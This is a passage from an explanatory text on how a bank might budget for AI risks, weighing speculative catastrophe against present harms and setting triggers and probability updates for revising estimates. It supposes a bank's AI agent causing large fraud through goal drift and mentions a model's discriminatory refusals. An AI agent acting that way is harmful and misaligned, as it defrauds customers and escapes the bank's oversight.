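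Much of the disagreement is about how likely the catastrophe is and how much of the risk the money would remove. Suppose a consultant offers the bank a $100,000 program against an AI disaster that would cost the world $100 billion. If the annual probability is one in a million, the expected harm is $100,000, so even a program that eliminated the risk would avert less harm than spending the money on preventing wrong answers. If the probability is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $10 million, and a program that removed 2 percent of the risk would avert $200,000. But a bank that only uses a model is unlikely to remove even 2 percent of a worldwide risk. The model's developer might remove much more, so the scenario can justify a large share of the developer's budget and almost none of the bank's.

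Present harms remain just as important under this reasoning. The bank can reduce discriminatory refusals and wrong answers now, and the customers they hurt shouldn't be left worse off so that it can guard against a speculative disaster. If the bank funds its protected minimum from its least productive spending, it can prepare for rare failures without weakening the safeguards those customers rely on.

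### What should change the budget

The bank can more easily avoid both neglect and overreaction if it decides in advance what would change its mind. The European Commission's code lists reasons for a developer to update its risk report, including new abilities or tools, changes in how people use a model, serious incidents or near misses with it or a similar model, and evidence that earlier tests were misleading. The bank could adapt the list as follows.

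| New evidence | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| A test result crosses a limit set in advance | Stops the release or the agent immediately |
| The bank has a case or near miss of its own | Investigates at once and revises the estimate |
| A model the bank uses fails at another firm | Checks for the same fault within days |
| The agent gets a new model, a new tool or a higher refund limit | Repeats the tests before the change takes effect |
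| Research shows that a test misses many failures | Widens the range of the estimate and looks for a better test |
| A news story describes a failure in an unrelated system | Discusses it at the next scheduled review |

Xavier recommends reviewing such arrangements every three or six months and treating media coverage as an early warning rather than a complete measure of harm. A manager who wants to remove a safeguard at one of these reviews should have to show that the risk has fallen or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

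One report of a large fraud at another bank, however alarming, is no reason for this bank to raise its risk estimate or its budget, because such reports are expected even if the estimate is right. The bank put its own annual chance of a large fraud caused by goal drift at 4 percent. Suppose 1,000 banks run similar agents and face the same risk. About 40 would have such a fraud every year, and if half of the cases reached the news, managers would see about 20 reports. Fifty reports in a year would justify a higher estimate, because they would suggest about 100 cases, or an annual probability of 10 percent.

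A case at the bank itself would raise the estimate much more. The bank gave its 4 percent estimate the same weight as one case in 25 years. If a fraud happened next year, the estimate would become two cases in 26 years, or 7.7 percent. The expected harm would rise from $1.4 million to about $2.7 million, and the first $100,000 spent on goal drift would avert about $670,000 instead of $350,000.
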